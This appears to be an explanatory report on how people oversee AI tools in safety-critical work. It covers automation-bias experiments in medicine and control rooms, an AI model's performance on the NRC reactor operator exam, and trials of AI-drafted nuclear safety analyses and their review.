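| Controller | Predictions and recommendations for one sector of airspace | Continuously | Accept, change or override a recommendation, or temporarily switch off an AI function |
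| Supervisor | The tools and the controllers' workload across several sectors | Throughout the shift | Merge or split sectors, reassign work, disable a faulty system |
| Experienced controllers, safety engineers and AI developers | Patterns of error across many flights | At regular reviews, such as weekly or monthly, and after incidents | Trace causes, retrain or redesign the system, switch to a backup in an emergency |
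| Compliance and audit staff | Whether the organisation follows its regulations | Through ongoing checks, at scheduled audits and after serious incidents | Demand evidence, order corrections, suspend a system or a person |

Suppose the AI recommends that a flight turn left to avoid another aircraft. The controller notices that the turn would bring the flight close to a third aircraft arriving from the next sector, and tells the pilot to climb instead. The controller has to do this quickly, because aircraft can't stop and wait. If controllers in other sectors are rejecting similar recommendations, the engineers who review the logged overrides may trace the recommendations to a poor wind estimate. A corrected version of the system often has to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it.

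The controller in this example does not need to know why the wind estimate was poor, and the engineers can find out afterwards where the third aircraft was. But the arrangement only works if they communicate. Gaube and colleagues warn that oversight can fail if it is unclear whether the controller or the supervisor should act, or if the controller has too much to do.

The researchers wrote the example to illustrate how to document oversight, so it is not evidence that such an arrangement catches errors. It is also ahead of common practice. In January 2026, Carvell and colleagues wrote that existing tools predicted flight paths and possible conflicts without suggesting what to do about them.

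### Does the reviewer have to be a domain expert?

Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, distinguish domain experts, who can do the task themselves, from oversight experts, who are trained to detect AI failures. If oversight expertise were enough, an organisation could prepare reviewers without first training them as engineers or controllers, which would save years.

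Many AI failures follow patterns that a domain expert would not think to look for, and some are visible only across hundreds of outputs. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that practising on a system's errors in training can help people spot them later.

Domain experts seem to want to know an AI's strengths and weaknesses when they check its work. Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to learn where the AI was strong or weak and look for likely mistakes. However, the study recorded how participants experienced the task, so it doesn't establish that this approach catches more errors.

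The air traffic test is a good argument for using domain experts. The programs had kept every aircraft the required distance apart, so recognising that Hawk's instructions were unsafe took knowledge of how controllers ensure safety, not just of how such programs fail. Experts don't always agree, though. When at least seven instructors independently scored each of 19 runs by trainees and programs, the average correlation between their scores was 0.59 (1 would mean they ranked the runs identically). That is far better than chance, but one instructor could still pass a run that another would fail.

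For most safety decisions, the reviewer should be a domain expert who has also learned how the AI tool fails. An oversight expert can warn that a tool often leaves valves out of its lists, but only someone who knows the plant can identify which valve is missing from a particular list. Oversight experts are better suited to studying patterns across many outputs, and they can be the sole reviewers when outputs can be checked against a clear answer key.

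### How a regulator certifies competence

The NRC licenses the people who operate US reactors. Its examination has a written part, on which candidates must score at least 80% without rounding up, and an operating test. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (Hwang, Lee and Alam, 2026) describes the examination.

Until 2021, candidates took a general examination of 50 multiple-choice questions on plant components, reactor theory and thermodynamics. The NRC ended this separate examination in March 2022. Another written examination covers the candidate's own plant. In the operating test, candidates must show that they can apply what they know. Once licensed, they must keep practising to stay qualified.

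Together, these tests cover most of the expertise a reviewer needs, including knowledge of the particular plant and the ability to follow a changing situation. The NRC designed them for people running a reactor with conventional instruments, so a licence is not evidence that its holder knows how an AI assistant fails. An examination also cannot show whether the operator will be well rested or have a working override when it matters.

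### What happened when AI took the written examination

In July 2026, Hwang and colleagues tested the AI model Gemma 4 31B on 14 of the general papers, which the NRC had set between 2015 and 2021 for the two main types of US reactor. They left out three questions that the NRC had deleted, so 697 remained. Anyone can download the model and run it on a single workstation, and the researchers chose it because many plants can't send their documents to an outside company's model.

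The researchers tried eight versions. Some had extra training on 3,577 other examination questions, with explanations written by a stronger AI. Some could look up passages in US Department of Energy handbooks, which they had split either by section or into pieces of equal length.

| Version of the model | Correct answers | Papers passed, of 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no handbooks | 51.94% | 0 |
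| Original, handbooks in equal pieces | 62.27% | 0 |
| Original, handbooks by section | 64.56% | 0 |
| Extra training, no handbooks | 75.61% | 4 |
| Extra training, handbooks in equal pieces | 79.77% | 8 |
| Extra training, handbooks by section | 77.62% | 5 |
| Extra training with handbook passages, equal pieces | 77.47% | 5 |
| Extra training with handbook passages, by section | 75.47% | 4 |

The best version was almost exactly at the pass mark. Its 8 passes out of 14 (57%) are close to what a candidate with an 80% chance of getting each question right would achieve, since that candidate would pass a 50-question paper a little under 60% of the time, depending on which questions came up. Hwang and colleagues note that nobody would call a person with this record reliably qualified.

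The researchers did not test the leading closed models, which are much larger and would probably score higher. They also left out the site-specific examination and the operating test, and the general papers do not cover technical specifications or emergency procedures.

The errors are more useful to a reviewer than the overall score. The best version answered 83% of the text-only questions correctly but only 68% of those with a figure, such as a piping diagram. The original model had scored 71% on the questions with figures, so the extra training and the handbooks greatly improved only the text-only results. On one 2015 exam paper, the best version scored 11 points below its average for that reactor type, while the original model scored only 4 points below its own. The researchers suspect that the extra training neglected some of the topics on that paper, and an operator using the model would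 have had no warning of this gap.

Even a perfect score would show only that a model can choose the right answer to a question about general principles. A correct answer on the examination earns the same credit even if the reasoning behind it is faulty. Candidates also get a specific question and four options, one of which they know is right. A reviewer with a 40-page AI draft has neither, and first has to notice that something might be wrong.

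This limit applies to human candidates too, which is why the NRC also requires an operating test. But a person who passes the written exam has usually spent months around a plant and learned much that the exam doesn't cover. An AI model may have learned the answers without that experience, so the same score is weaker evidence of wider competence.

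## How well do experts catch errors in AI output?

How many errors get past a reviewer depends on how many outputs the AI produces, how often they are wrong, and how often the reviewer misses a wrong one:

undetected errors = outputs × error rate × miss rate

The miss rate is 1 minus the detection rate. Suppose an AI tool drafts 1,000 maintenance instructions, 1% are wrong, and the reviewer catches 70% of the wrong ones. On average, 3 errors remain (1,000 × 0.01 × 0.3).

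Suppose a better version of the tool gets only 0.1% of drafts wrong, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches only 40% of its errors. On average, 0.6 errors remain in 1,000 drafts (1,000 × 0.001 × 0.6). The plant is safer, although the reviewer has become much worse at checking. Even a reviewer who approved every draft unread would leave an average of only 1 error.

Greater volume can cancel this gain. If the plant uses the better tool to produce 5,000 drafts, 3 errors remain, as before. The formula also counts a wrong form number and a wrong valve position as one error each, so the plant is worse off if the remaining errors do more than five times as much harm on average as the earlier ones. This could happen if developers remove the obvious mistakes first and the subtle ones are more dangerous.

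The formula also leaves out the harm a reviewer does by replacing a correct output with a wrong one.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

A reviewer who checks ten of the better tool's drafts every working day would see a wrong one about once every 100 working days. With a detection rate of 40%, the reviewer would catch one about every 250 working days, or roughly once a working year. The reviewer therefore gets almost no practice at recognising the tool's mistakes and almost no reward for looking for them.

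When people learn that an aid is usually right, they may stop checking it carefully, which psychologists call learned carelessness. In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, Stein (2026), of the Breakthrough Institute, applies this idea to nuclear safety reviews and argues that an aid that is right 95% of the time may cause its most serious failures after its users have learned that checking is usually unnecessary.

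Learned carelessness contributes to automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated aid's output, or to overlook what it does not flag, despite available evidence to the contrary. Researchers distinguish errors of omission from errors of commission. Suppose an AI tool compares a revised valve procedure with the plant's licence and lists three of the four discrepancies. An engineer who fixes those three and signs off makes an error of omission. If the tool reports that the valve closes within its time limit, and the engineer accepts this although the test record in the same folder shows a slower time, the engineer makes an error of commission.

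In document review, omissions are probably harder to prevent than wrong statements. An engineer can check a wrong statement against its source, but to find a discrepancy the tool missed, the engineer has to repeat the search that the tool was supposed to save.

An AI can also limit which explanations an expert considers, an effect Stein calls hypothesis narrowing. If the AI's summary attributes a pump failure to a worn seal, the engineer may examine the seal thoroughly and never consider vibration.

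### Experiments with wrong advice

Medicine has the best controlled evidence. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital clinicians in 13 US states for *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. They assessed two cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard AI model, and three with predictions from a systematically biased one. About half the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

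| What the clinicians saw | Diagnostic accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% |
| Standard AI | 2.9 points higher |
| Standard AI with explanations | 4.4 points higher |
| Biased AI | 11.3 points lower |
| Biased AI with explanations | 9.1 points lower |

Explanations recovered only about 2 points of the loss from biased AI, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

Without explanations, the biased model lowered accuracy almost four times as much as the standard model raised it. On these figures, AI help would raise average accuracy if fewer than about one case in five came with biased advice (2.9 ÷ (2.9 + 11.3) is about 0.20). This assumes that clinicians would react the same way if bad advice were rarer. If they became more trusting, each piece of bad advice would do more harm.

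The effect was much larger in a mammography experiment. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed an AI had produced. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* applied a similar design to brain scans. Nine readers examined 20 scans with and without AI, which in some cases marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The table gives the results of both experiments by reader experience.

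| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Brain scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Brain scans rated unremarkable, false AI finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience helped. The most experienced readers of brain scans weren't swayed at all, although there were only nine readers in total. But in the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

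These percentages should not be applied directly even to working hospitals. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that the suggestions in the mammography experiment did not come from a real AI product. They were also wrong 30% of the time, and most hospitals would presumably stop using a tool with that error rate. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the gap between the columns partly reflects how much the correct suggestions helped. A radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion but chose another wrong rating counted as a failure, so the detection rate may have been somewhat higher than the table implies.

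An engineer who checks a draft can open the document it cites, while a radiologist has to interpret a shadow on an image. Engineers may therefore catch more errors than these radiologists did, at least when they open the document.

Stein collects several other medical results. In controlled studies of computer advice, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 6% to 11% of cases. Trainee doctors reading heart tracings were right 57% of the time, but only 48% of the time when a computer gave deliberately inaccurate interpretations.

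Experts can also trust an AI too little. Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard Medical School described a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays, according to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*. The AI was more accurate than 78% of them on a standard measure, yet AI help did not improve their average accuracy. Rajpurkar attributed this to the radiologists giving the AI's output too little weight. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would have made this worse. They need to know when to be sceptical, which takes knowledge of either the case or the tool.

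### Control rooms and cockpits

Experiments in infrastructure are fewer and smaller. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the closest to an operator's job, in which 47 people ran a simulated formaldehyde plant. About half had an AI system that detected faults, suggested what to do and recommended exact control settings. Each participant dealt with three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes.

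The group with AI reacted faster, brought the plant back to normal sooner and followed the operating instructions more accurately. The consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups. People with AI reported a lower workload but also scored lower on situational awareness, their grasp of what was happening in the plant. During critical alarms, they looked more at the AI's suggestion and less at the written procedure.

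The paper's abstract reports an increase in situational awareness, but its detailed results point to a decrease. The published paper also reports better overall performance with AI, while an earlier version, *Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, reported the opposite. Participants rated their familiarity with control rooms at only 2 out of 5 on average, so they were not typical operators.

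More importantly, the researchers treated the AI's recommendations as optimal, so nobody had to catch a wrong one. The experiment supports the claim that when the AI is right, operators save time by watching its recommendation instead of the procedure. It also gives reason to worry that these operators are less likely to notice when the AI is wrong, but it doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

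The nuclear evidence has a similar gap. Abbas and colleagues describe a 2012 experiment by Hsieh and colleagues in which 32 graduate students, trained to about the level of new operators, had to identify the right procedure for an abnormal event. A support system cut both their errors and their decision time by 25%. This is good evidence that such systems help when they work.

In a 2005 simulation, experienced air traffic controllers used a tool that identified possible conflicts between aircraft several minutes ahead. When the tool failed near the end of the exercise, considerably fewer controllers noticed a conflict than when they worked without the tool. Those who missed it made an omission error, even though they knew how to do the task.

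Stein reports that pilots in simulators also made errors of commission, following automated recommendations that contradicted both their own earlier assessment and other available evidence. Some had said beforehand that they would not shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, but then did so. An organisation therefore can't find out how its operators will react to bad advice just by asking them.

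Such mistakes killed three people in 2003, when operators of the US Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft that the system had classified as threats. A later analysis, which Stein cites, attributed the mistakes to unwarranted trust in the classifications and to training that put too little emphasis on checking them independently. Stein notes that the operators were well trained and the system was highly reliable. Checking would have taken effort when the operators had the least time for it.

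Power grid operators need the same kind of test, because some of their control rooms already use AI. Viebahn, Niforatos and Koster give the example of GridOptions, a decision support tool at the grid operator TenneT, in *Designing for human-AI teaming in power system control room decision support*. A simulator session with a few deliberately wrong recommendations would show how many of these errors operators catch, and its results would apply to real shifts much better than those of any mammogram study.

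### When AI help improves the result anyway

The strongest counter-evidence comes from a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI. In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, so the share missed at screening was about a quarter lower. False alarms were no more common with AI. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common, though this difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

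The Swedish result is compatible with the experiment that used planted wrong suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues measured how radiologists respond to wrong advice, and they made the advice wrong often. The Swedish researchers measured the final result of using a real tool, whose mistakes were much rarer. Radiologists in the Swedish trial may have missed many of the AI's errors, and the women would still have been better off. That would match the formula's example, in which the reviewer gets worse but the result improves.

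The trial is much better evidence than the small experiments for deciding whether to use AI in breast screening. It is less useful for judging whether a plant's engineers would catch a dangerous error, since a few such errors could matter more than better average performance.

Across many tasks, people usually do better with AI than without it, but not as well as they could. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 370 comparisons from 74 studies, mostly of older kinds of AI. *AutoAnalysis*, published by the same researchers in October 2026, combines 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI. Both express differences in standard deviations so that they can pool results from very different tasks.

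| Comparison | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, compared with people alone | 0.64 higher | 0.53 higher |
| People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | 0.23 lower | 0.35 lower |

The second row is a problem for anyone who relies on a human check, because when the AI alone is better than the person, the person's changes tend to make the result worse. In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone only where people were already better than the AI. This is another reason to choose reviewers who know the subject well, and it suggests that a reviewer who is weaker than the tool should not be free to overrule it on routine matters.

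However, a reviewer who introduces several minor errors but stops one dangerous action may lower the average score and still be worth having. Most of the studies didn't test the AI alone, so the 2026 figure in the second row rests on only 171 comparisons. Results also varied greatly between studies.

AI agents did most of the work for *AutoAnalysis*, which is an unusual weakness in evidence on this subject. They searched for papers, judged which to include and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked 30 papers at each of three stages and had a model from another family check more, though they acknowledge that models from different families may still make similar errors. The overall pattern is probably sound because it matches the 2024 analysis, which people carried out on an almost entirely different set of studies.

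How people and AI share the work also seems to matter. In the 2026 analysis, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, although the researchers did not establish that this division caused the improvement. Liu and colleagues separately analyzed 52 health care studies and, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, found that clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when either the clinician or the AI handed the case to the other.

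*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) reports more encouraging results for people who could work with an AI interactively. They improved by 16 to 24 percentage points on average, and gained even on questions the AI could not answer alone. In another dataset, people who only received the AI's advice gained nothing on the questions it got wrong. A reviewer who receives a finished draft is more like the second group. Letting the reviewer question the tool and ask for alternatives might help, but the two datasets differed in other ways, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of interaction.

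### Does more time help?

Most research on automation bias concerns decisions that take seconds or minutes, while a nuclear safety review can take months. Stein argues that slow review has advantages. Reviewers have time to look at the evidence, several people examine important cases, and reviewers have to justify their conclusions in writing, which gives others something to challenge.

Each of these protections can fail. A reviewer can copy the AI's reasoning into the written justification without thinking about it. Several people can each assume someone else has checked the AI's output. Applications may be too long for anyone to take in fully, which makes it tempting to rely on an AI's check for missing material. Over months or years, reviewers may get used to a tool that is nearly always right and lose some of the skill needed to check it.

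Stein acknowledges that direct evidence about AI in nuclear regulatory review is limited. The experiments cited for the benefits of slow decisions are about how people take risks under time pressure, not how they check documents. Stein also notes that the clinicians in the study by Jabbour and colleagues deferred to the biased AI even without the usual time pressure of a hospital. Extra time helps only if reviewers use it to look at the evidence.

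Slow review seems likely to catch more of the errors that are obvious from a source document. It probably helps less with errors of omission, because the reviewer may have no reason to look for them. Nobody seems to have measured either effect for AI-drafted safety documents.

Researchers know even less about what happens after long use. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 dealt with how users change as they gain experience with the advice. They propose comparing, at the same point in a trial, people who have had the tool all along with people who have just received it. The experienced users have probably become too trusting if they do worse, and have probably learned when to rely on the tool if they do better.

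Many trials have each user review some cases with the AI's advice and others without it, chosen at random. Wang and Baiocchi show that this design gives misleading results if seeing the advice on one case changes how the user handles the next. Reviewers' detection rate may change a lot after the first month, so it makes sense for a plant to measure it again after a year or two.

### Which remedies have worked?

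Personal accountability is one of the best-supported safeguards. Stein cites experiments from 2000 by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people who felt personally accountable for their decisions made fewer errors of both omission and commission. Having to comply with a procedure did not have the same effect. A signature may therefore do little if the signer sees it as a formality. Asking a named engineer to explain what they checked and why they agree with the output is closer to what worked in the experiments.

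In the same research, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag. If every team member relies on the same alert, they can all miss a problem that doesn't trigger it, so a second reviewer should work from the original evidence.

Training works better when people experience a failure than when they only hear that failures are possible. Stein reports that pilots who faced deliberate automation failures in training became less prone to automation bias, though not immune. Telling users that a system is imperfect is not enough, since automation bias has appeared in studies where they already knew this.

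AI explanations have a mixed record. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, they did not significantly reduce the harm from biased AI. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI's predictions. It reached 88.5% when the AI also highlighted the parts of the image behind its prediction, but this further gain was not significant. In the much larger *AutoAnalysis*, the advantage of people with AI over people alone was greater when the AI gave explanations. So explanations may make an AI more useful on average without giving reviewers what they most need, which is protection from its mistakes.

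The 2024 meta-analysis found no sign that displaying the AI's confidence made human-AI combinations better than the person or the AI alone. Dratsch suggested displaying it as an improvement, in comments to RSNA, the radiologists' society that published the mammography study. Rajpurkar has proposed letting the AI handle the cases where it is confident and showing its advice to clinicians only when the clinicians are unsure. This would avoid some bad advice, but nobody would catch the errors the AI makes when it is confident.

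For conclusions important to safety, Stein recommends that a qualified reviewer form an initial assessment before seeing the AI's output. This should at least prevent the AI's output from determining what the reviewer looks for. It may not be enough, because the clinicians who switched from right to wrong answers, and some of the pilots, had already reached the right answer on their own. It would probably work better if the reviewer had to record the first assessment and explain any later change, since it is easy to abandon an opinion that nobody else has seen.

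Feedback may be the most promising remedy that researchers have neglected. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 studies in the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 told participants the right answer after each case, and the typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. When people received explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With both explanations and feedback, they did about 0.3 better, although the uncertainty range included zero.

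This makes sense, because an explanation only helps people judge an AI if they can find out whether convincing explanations tend to come with correct answers. But none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between them could explain the result.

Infrastructure reviewers usually lack feedback. A plant could provide it by adding deliberate errors to real drafts, telling reviewers which ones they missed, and removing those errors before the documents are issued. The plant could also use the results to calculate its own miss rate for the formula.

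## How is AI-drafted nuclear safety analysis checked in practice?

In a safety analysis, a reactor's developer describes the plant and its protective equipment, identifies the hazards, works out what would happen in each accident and explains why the plant would still protect people. For example, if a coolant pipe could break, engineers estimate how likely the break is, calculate how hot the fuel would get and show which equipment would keep it cool enough.

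### From the developer to the regulator

The developer's analysts write the safety analysis, using results from the engineers who design the core, the cooling system and the building. Who reviews it depends on the type of project. The US Department of Energy authorises test reactors under its own programme, and it reviews a preliminary analysis of the design, then a fuller analysis of the finished plant. In June 2026, its Idaho office approved the preliminary analysis for a project by the reactor company Oklo, according to Nuclear News.

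A commercial reactor in the US needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), where specialists in fields such as structures and heat removal review the chapters of the application that cover their field. If a specialist finds a gap or doubts an argument, the NRC sends the developer a formal request for additional information. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas et al., 2026) puts a typical round of question and answer at 60 to 90 days. NuScale, which designs small reactors, received more than 4,000 such questions about its first design and spent over $500 million and 2 million hours of work on the application.

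A company that tests a reactor under the Department of Energy and then wants to sell it must present much of the same analysis in two formats. In November 2026, the NRC issued guidance to help such companies reuse their earlier work, according to Headwaters Wire's *NRC issues guidance on licensing reactor designs DOE or DOW previously authorized* (2026). The guidance is voluntary and covers only some of the requirements. Converting one format into the other is slow and repetitive, and the Department of Energy chose this task for its best-known trial of AI drafting.

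### A 208-page draft in one day

In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, an AI tool from the company Everstar, had converted a preliminary safety analysis into part of an NRC licence application. The analysis covered a generic gas-cooled reactor design that Idaho National Laboratory uses for studies. Gordian produced 208 pages in about one day, and the department says a human team would typically need four to six weeks.

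Nuclear News reports that experts had written the source documents Gordian used, including the safety analyses for the reactor, the test facility and the Idaho site. Gordian searched them for relevant passages and drafted its text from those passages, with citations. Experts had also written instructions for each step, which set out what each section must contain and required the tool to check its own work.

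One expert then reviewed the result and described it as "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is the first issue of a document, which engineers expect to correct. The one day covers only the drafting, and the department has not said how long the expert's review took or how many corrections the draft needed. The four to six weeks is a typical figure rather than a measurement of how long people took to write the same chapter.

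Gordian also flagged places where the source documents disagreed or lacked information that an NRC application needs. The department calls this list of gaps comprehensive but did not include it in the announcement. Some gaps were inevitable, since engineers write a preliminary analysis before they have finished the design. To find out whether the list was complete, an expert would have to make a separate list without seeing Gordian's and compare the two. Neither the announcement nor Nuclear News mentions such a comparison.

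The trial revealed one serious weakness. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that Gordian needed to improve at distinguishing a parameter's safety limit from its operating range.

Suppose gas normally leaves a reactor's core at 700 to 750°C, and the safety limit is 850°C because engineers can't rule out fuel damage above that. The worst accident in the analysis raises the temperature by 80°C, so gas that starts at 750°C reaches 830°C, which is within the limit. But if the draft mistakenly gives 850°C as the top of the operating range, operators could run the reactor at that temperature, and the same accident would take it to 930°C. The opposite mistake, giving 750°C as the safety limit, would make operators treat a small, harmless rise as a serious violation.

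A citation wouldn't expose either mistake, because both numbers are in the source documents. A reviewer who looked up 850°C would find it there and would catch the error only if they knew what the number is for.

The department plans to have a second AI agent compare drafts with NRC guidance, and to develop a scoring system that grades confidence in Gordian's work. The second agent should be good at detecting a missing section, but it may be worse at detecting a swapped limit because general guidance doesn't contain the right temperatures for a particular reactor.

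### What specialists found in the Idaho draft

Idaho National Laboratory published a much more detailed account of a weaker tool. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) used unfinished Microsoft software to draft one chapter of a safety analysis for a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in an Idaho test facility. The chapter gave an overview of the plant and its safety case. The software ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, because the government's cloud service had not yet approved anything newer. The service was due to retire GPT-4o a month after the study came out.

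Nuclear safety analysts who reviewed the chapter found it wordy and repetitive, with too much detail for an overview but few of the numbers they expected. Some sections described the content they should have included instead of providing it. The draft also contained instructions meant for the AI and parts of a conversation between the AI agents that wrote it.

The technical errors were more worrying. The draft described boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which belong to other types of reactor. It also gave the reactor's thermal power as 600 megawatts, although the test facility can host reactors of at most 20 megawatts. One analyst suspected that the model was generalising from larger gas-cooled reactors.

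The analysts nevertheless considered the chapter a useful start, and estimated that it could save about 50% of the time needed to write the document by hand. Nobody timed the work, either with AI or by hand. Sinha Roy and colleagues call the saving an estimate in some places and "demonstrated" in others. The Department of Energy's March announcement cites a study from the same research centre as showing that AI could also cut regulatory review time by up to 50%. No regulator took part in the Idaho case study, so it provides no evidence that AI shortens reviews.

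Many of the faults have simple explanations. The people who wrote the prompts were not safety specialists, the software couldn't read tables or images, and the feature that checks a whole document for consistency wasn't working. The design was also unfinished, so some of the missing numbers did not exist yet.

Newer models would also help. In a separate test, the team gave the same prompt for one section to the Microsoft tool, ChatGPT running GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They scored the results from 1 to 5 on accuracy, technical detail, completeness and citations. The Microsoft tool averaged 2.5, ChatGPT 3.3 and Claude 5.

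The most dangerous error in that test was the Microsoft tool's limit for how much the reactor's containment building may leak in a pressure test. The design allows up to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second, but the tool gave 10,500, a number that none of the source documents supported. If the pressure-test procedure used that limit, a building that leaked almost twice as much as the design allows could pass. ChatGPT gave the correct limit but left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down automatically when something goes wrong.

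The table shows what a reviewer would need in order to notice each fault.

| Fault | Tool | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions to the AI left in the text | Microsoft | Careful reading |
| Reactor power of 600 megawatts | Microsoft | Knowledge of this facility |
| Safety systems from another type of reactor | Microsoft | Knowledge of this reactor design |
| Leak limit of 10,500 instead of 5,500 | Microsoft | The design document |
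| No mention of the reactor protection system | ChatGPT | Knowledge of what the section should cover |

Better models will probably remove the fault in the first row, stray instructions to the AI, before the others. Drafts will then be more pleasant to read, but reviewers will lose a sign that nobody has cleaned up the text. Stein's account of automation bias suggests that they will look less hard for a wrong leak limit in a polished draft.

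The tool's settings also affect which errors a reviewer should expect. One setting determines how closely a passage from the source documents must match the request before the tool passes it to the model. When the team set it low, the draft included plausible features, such as decontamination facilities, without clearly tying them to the project's documents. When they set it as high as possible, the draft omitted real details, including the wind and snow loads on the building. A reviewer who has learned to look for invented features could therefore miss omissions after someone raises the setting.

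Reactors with unusual designs may be the hardest test for AI drafting. The American Nuclear Society's *INL to use Microsoft’s AI to streamline nuclear licensing* (2025) reports that the laboratory said the tool could be especially useful for advanced reactors, whose fuels and coolants often differ from those of conventional plants. But AI training data probably includes much more about conventional plants, and the Idaho draft used material from them.

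The laboratory's slides for an NRC workshop, *AI For Permitting*, propose that experts ask the questions a regulator would and that the team quantify error rates, but the case study includes the experts' comments and no error rate. The team had no approved document in the same format to compare the draft with. They also note that there is no objective standard for judging AI-written nuclear documents.

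### How the NRC uses AI in its own reviews

When a draft reaches the NRC, the agency's reviewers may use AI to read it. Their main tool is SimplifAI, a chatbot the agency launched in August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and uses NRC documents instead of the web to answer questions. According to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), the agency intends SimplifAI to make staff more productive, not to replace its experts, and doesn't require anyone to use it.

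Most of the NRC's other uses of AI were still pilots in March 2026, and it was testing models from OpenAI and Google on public data only. The agency planned to extend AI that year to inspections, licensing and acceptance reviews, in which staff decide whether an application is complete enough to review. In September, it was rewriting its AI strategy (Wilkinson, 2026, *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*).

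In June, Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, said that AI was shortening licensing reviews, by months according to the article's headline (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*).

Reviews have become faster. The NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* lists a construction permit for TerraPower that took 18 months instead of the scheduled 27, and a review of NuScale's newer design that took 22 months instead of 24. But the NRC approved the NuScale design in May 2025, before it launched SimplifAI, so something else must have shortened that review. Political pressure is one possible cause. An executive order signed that month required the NRC to set deadlines of no more than 12 or 18 months for its decisions.

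The TerraPower review took a third less time than scheduled but used only 11% fewer resources than estimated, so staff apparently did most of the expected work and did it faster. To find out how much AI contributed, the NRC would have to compare similar reviews with and without it, and record reviewers' hours as well as completion dates.

### Fewer specialists to do the checking

The NRC is losing the people who would check AI drafts. In September 2026, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that the NRC had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026. Most of those who left retired voluntarily. According to GAO's *Nuclear Power*, the NRC expects a large increase in applications for advanced reactors.

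In 2024, Congress passed the ADVANCE Act, which let the NRC hire people directly, pay them more flexibly and award larger bonuses. In two years the agency gave $335,000 in performance bonuses to 18 people and did not use the other two powers. Officials told GAO that they first needed a new planning tool to identify which staff the agency lacked most. They have postponed the tool several times, most recently to the last quarter of 2026.

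The experience the NRC has lost may matter more than the number of people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that 510 people, many of them senior experts, had left in 16 months, while the agency had hired 59. He said "interns and fellows" would replace them, according to FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism* (2026). The White House had proposed cutting another 196 positions, or 7% of the workforce.

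A new reviewer with SimplifAI can find the right regulation as quickly as an experienced one. That helps with some checks, but probably not with catching a swapped safety limit or a missing protection system, because the reviewer has to suspect that something is wrong before searching.

The remaining staff also have to rewrite the rules they apply. The NRC's current overhaul includes 27 rulemakings and 71 guidance documents, according to a letter published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) in September, which also includes a question about how many staff hours the rulemakings have taken. Rapid rule changes also put AI drafts at risk of being outdated, because a model may follow guidance that has changed since its training. A reviewer who learned the same older guidance may not notice.

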